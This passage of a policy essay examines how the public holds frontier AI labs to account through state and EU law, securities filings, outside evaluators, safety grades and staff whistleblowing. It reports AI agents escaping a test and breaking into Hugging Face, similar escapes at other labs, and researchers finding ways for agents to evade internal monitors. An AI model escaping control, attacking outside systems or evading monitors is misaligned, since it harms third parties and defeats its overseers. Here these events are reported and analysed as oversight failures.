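Published rules are also useful before any law exists, because they let people outside the company's leadership make precise complaints. Because Google's 2018 list was public, reporters noticed when the company dropped its weapons pledge. Anyone can compare what OpenAI did about Astra with the word "halt". Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic may also be able to sue if they relied on false statements about its safety practices, so a specific promise carries some legal risk even when no law required it.

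## Answering to the public: the state, outside evaluators and staff

Published safety rules are of little use to outsiders who can't find out what the company did. They may find out from documents the law requires, from testers the company lets in, or from its staff. Some outsiders can then sue or impose a fine, but most can only complain.

### Publishing a framework becomes a legal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them.

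Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 therefore gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but only while the company keeps them in its framework. The company can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. A lab could drop its rule about two months of testing in the morning, release the model in the afternoon and explain the change a month later. (A court might hold the lab to the old version until the new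 one appeared, but nobody seems to have tested this.)

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT. The main addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to write detailed rules. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

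The European Union's AI Act has covered the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
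| Safety framework | Published | Published | Under the code, sent to the Commission's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Protection for staff who report | Special rules for staff who work on these risks | Only the state's general whistleblower law | The EU's general whistleblower law |
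| Who can seek or impose fines | The attorney general | Mainly the attorney general | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a lab gains $2 billion by skipping two months of tests, so a single $1 million fine would take back a two-thousandth of the gain. If the lab had $68 billion of yearly revenue, four times Anthropic's in that quarter, the largest European fine would be:

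3% × $68 billion = $2.04 billion

That barely exceeds the gain, and only if the lab is certain to get caught and pay the maximum. The Commission's power to restrict a model or order it off the European market is probably a better deterrent.

No fine under SB 53 or the European rules for general-purpose models seems to be public so far. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group could do little more than publish its accusation.

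### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the California office that receives incident reports said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The hack nevertheless looks like the sort of incident a reporting law is meant to cover.

The explanation is in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

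- Someone steals, accesses or alters a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. Only the fourth situation is open to much dispute. The Institute for Law & AI examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois and thought it "far from clear" that the breach triggered a duty to report.

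Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and these didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of OpenAI's case because the company chose to disclose it. Escapes that hurt nobody are the least harmful way to learn how AI agents fail, but a threshold based on injuries leaves them out. Such a threshold makes some sense for cars, where small accidents are common and well understood.

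Even a legally required report would not have reached the public directly, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state will give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that omits the companies' names. Secrecy can be justified until a security flaw is fixed, but a summary without names can't help customers or voters decide which company to trust.

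California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need SB 53 to act. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a legal demand for information in September, and on November 16 he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The case has not yet gone to trial.

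The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than AI. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a judge counts violations. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models could matter more. Bonta is also suing the Foundation, asking the court to hold the body that oversees the company's mission responsible for a failure inside the company.

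Florida has gone further and sued a chief executive. Its Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of endangering users, especially children, and asks the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine on a company, so managers have more reason to worry about a case that names them.

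Federal policy toward AI developers has been mixed. In autumn 2026, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, while companies began to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. DWT thinks California's and New York's laws could be prime targets.

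### What a listing reveals

A publicly traded company must publish much more than SB 53 requires, though for investors' benefit. Anthropic must now file accounts every quarter and report certain events within four business days. These include the departure of a director or top executive, a change to the charter and any cybersecurity incident it judges important to investors. If a trust-elected director resigned today, as one did in May 2026, Anthropic would have to disclose the vacancy publicly within a week.

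If a near miss costs a company no money and drives away no customers, it may not matter enough to investors for the company to report it. Its filings can also describe a danger in general terms without revealing that a particular test went badly.

Penalties under securities law can be far larger than those under SB 53. Suppose a listed lab falsely claimed to have tested a model, and its market value of $1.5 trillion fell by 1% when the truth came out. Shareholders would lose $15 billion, and those who had bought at the inflated price could sue for their part of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also bring its own case. A lab's lawyers may therefore check its safety claims more carefully after a listing, though some will respond by making the claims vaguer. People harmed by the model who owned no shares couldn't sue under these laws.

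### Testers who need an invitation

Frameworks and filings mostly contain a company's own account of itself. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped its audit requirement. SB 53 does require a company to describe how it uses outside testers, but the company decides whom to invite, when, and what they may see.

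When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it better access than outsiders usually get, letting it read the model's reasoning and answering a list of questions about the model's training. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Evaluators can also be short of time; the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only a few days with new models.

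In 2026 OpenAI let two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for gaps in how it monitored its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, an important kind of training. METR published the results in October. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning for its most capable models.

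This is a good example of outsiders correcting a lab's conduct before anyone got hurt. But it depended on OpenAI's cooperation at every stage, since the company could have refused the researchers access or ignored their findings. An evaluator that relies on such invitations has some reason to be lenient, because the lab might invite someone else next time.

Legislators could reduce that pressure by requiring labs to admit testers the labs don't choose. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on December 8 that California lawmakers want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

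### Grades from a distance

People without an invitation can still grade what a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, does this in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and organised them into 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Eight independent experts then graded each company in each area. The overall grades were:

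| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is much smarter than people.

The grades are useful mostly for comparing companies. They depend on the experts' judgment, and a company that does good work in secret will score badly. They can also become outdated quickly. The experts finished grading before Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

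A company with a bad grade suffers no penalty except embarrassment, and companies can dismiss the institute as hostile because it has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The index probably has the most influence on people choosing an employer, who can use it to compare eight companies in a minute.

### Staff who know and may not say

Employees see problems that testers and graders miss, but a company can make it expensive for them to speak out. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

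Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, but *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within about a week of the first article, it told former employees that it would not take back theirs and released most of them from the promise. The press could not fine OpenAI, but the company needed to keep hiring, and few researchers would want to join on such terms.

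Under SB 53, certain employees may now report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and developers may not stop them or punish them for it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove with strong evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The act doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper, although the exit agreements came to light that way.

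California's AI whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer who notices a problem while training models may not be covered. The state's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer who reports a suspected violation of the law, which now includes a company breaking its own framework. It may not protect an engineer who reports a danger that violates neither the law nor the framework.

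New York's legislature removed the staff protections from the RAISE Act. The removal may matter less than it seems because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, the state's general law protects current and former employees who reasonably believe that a practice seriously endangers public safety.

One provision of SB 53 could help boards as much as the public. It requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff reports and to share those reports with directors at least quarterly, except with any director accused in them. A board that reads these reports regularly should be better prepared than OpenAI's was in 2023.

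#### Letters and leaks

Staff can also act together. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wanted these methods to exist before anyone needed them, which is easier to support than an immediate halt.

In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. The letter may have made this easier, but nobody can tell whether it changed their minds. Unlike the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023, the signatories made no threat, so their employers could ignore them at little risk.

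On November 24 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

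Outsiders can't check how many employees hold these views or see the tests behind them. If a lab keeps a model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish the report that SB 53 requires at release. It must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, but the public can't request a copy. The law may therefore require the least public disclosure about the models that worry staff most.

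### Asking the public

Two labs have tried consulting people who have no inside knowledge. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and used it to train a small model.

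In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on them did about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later used one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights, to train its Claude 3 models. The experiment therefore changed a real product slightly, but Anthropic chose which principle to keep and had never promised to adopt any.

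OpenAI set up a commission in April 2025, during the dispute over its restructuring, to advise on what its nonprofit should do for communities. The commission heard from more than 500 nonprofit and community leaders. In July, OpenAI responded with a $50 million fund, which later paid for grants to 208 American community groups. The fund equalled about 0.04% of the $130 billion stake that the nonprofit received that October.

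The commission's advice did not bind OpenAI. The commission's brief also did not cover whether the nonprofit should keep control, the question that mattered most to the company's critics. OpenAI settled that question separately with the two attorneys general, who could have gone to court.

A lab that wanted a consultation to affect its decisions could promise beforehand to adopt any proposal that passed a certain vote, or to publish its reasons for refusing. The second promise would be a very small burden on the lab, and participants could at least see why their proposals had been rejected.

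### Whether a company can be its own regulator

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, strongly disagrees that mission guardians, if they worked well enough, might make much of this outside oversight unnecessary. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he cites tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline to argue that companies often pay out profits to shareholders without ever making up for the harm their products did. He compares an unregulated market to a soccer match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half just to survive. On this view, one lab's good intentions are not enough because competitors put pressure on it to lower its standards, and much the same pressure makes it hard for a lab to wait when others don't.

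Strine's main proposal is strict liability. At least at first, a company would have to pay for harm its AI did to others even if nobody could show it had been careless. Later, the law might excuse companies that proved they had met certain standards, including a requirement that their system be safer than human decisions alone.

Strict liability works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose releasing a model two months early brings in $2 billion but has a one in 40 chance of doing $100 billion of damage to strangers. If the company must pay for that damage, its expected cost is $2.5 billion, so it will wait. But strict liability would not change the shareholders' choice in the earlier example of a possible $10 trillion disaster. That disaster would already wipe out their $1.5 trillion company, so owing the other $8.5 trillion adds nothing to their expected loss.

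Strine would deal with this by making investors pay when a company can't. But few people would buy shares if they risked losing their house, and no court could collect $8.5 trillion from investors. For the largest disasters, the law has to apply before the release, so someone has to decide which tests are enough.

Companies have the better argument here, since they know far more about their models than legislators do and can change a rule in days. Hochul complained that the RAISE Act as first drafted would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators are also slow. After the Hugging Face attack, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They presumably thought companies could agree on a pact sooner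 than three states could amend their laws.

AI companies' better information doesn't guarantee better decisions. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs that no regulator could have seen, and still thought the test could continue. Companies can also loosen their own rules as quickly as they tighten them. Their knowledge seems a stronger reason to require them to share it than to leave every decision to them.

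Amodei broadly accepts this. In November 2026 he proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their organizations. The law would also let the government block dangerous training and would replace Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait with a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at every frontier lab. He opposes a general pause.

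Anthropic had been circulating a milder bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which is very hard to show for a model that nobody has used yet. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

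David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself. A large company usually does this by supporting rules that it can easily afford to follow but a small rival can't. SB 53 limits this danger by exempting companies with less than $500 million of revenue from most of its duties, and a federal law could do the same.

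The charge seems to fit the October bill better than the November plan. A company would gain from replacing several state laws with one mild federal law that it had helped to write. A compulsory wait of two or three months would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. It might still help them later, if rivals that caught up had to wait too. Legislators can reduce the risk by taking advice from people who don't work for a lab, but such people are becoming harder to find. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former trustee who now works for Anthropic, co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should apply SB 53.

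Strine would also limit what companies can spend on politics, for instance by requiring a large majority of shareholders to approve it. Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spend heavily. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a rival group that opposes strict state laws. Strine's rule would cover Anthropic's gift but not Brockman's, because he used his own money.

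California may test some of these ideas before Congress does. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two bills introduced there on December 7. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that labs can spend on AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and require a delay before a new model can help with that research. Mowshowitz endorses both, but admits that a year earlier he wouldn't have supported anything like SB 27 because he would have been too worried about clumsy enforcement.
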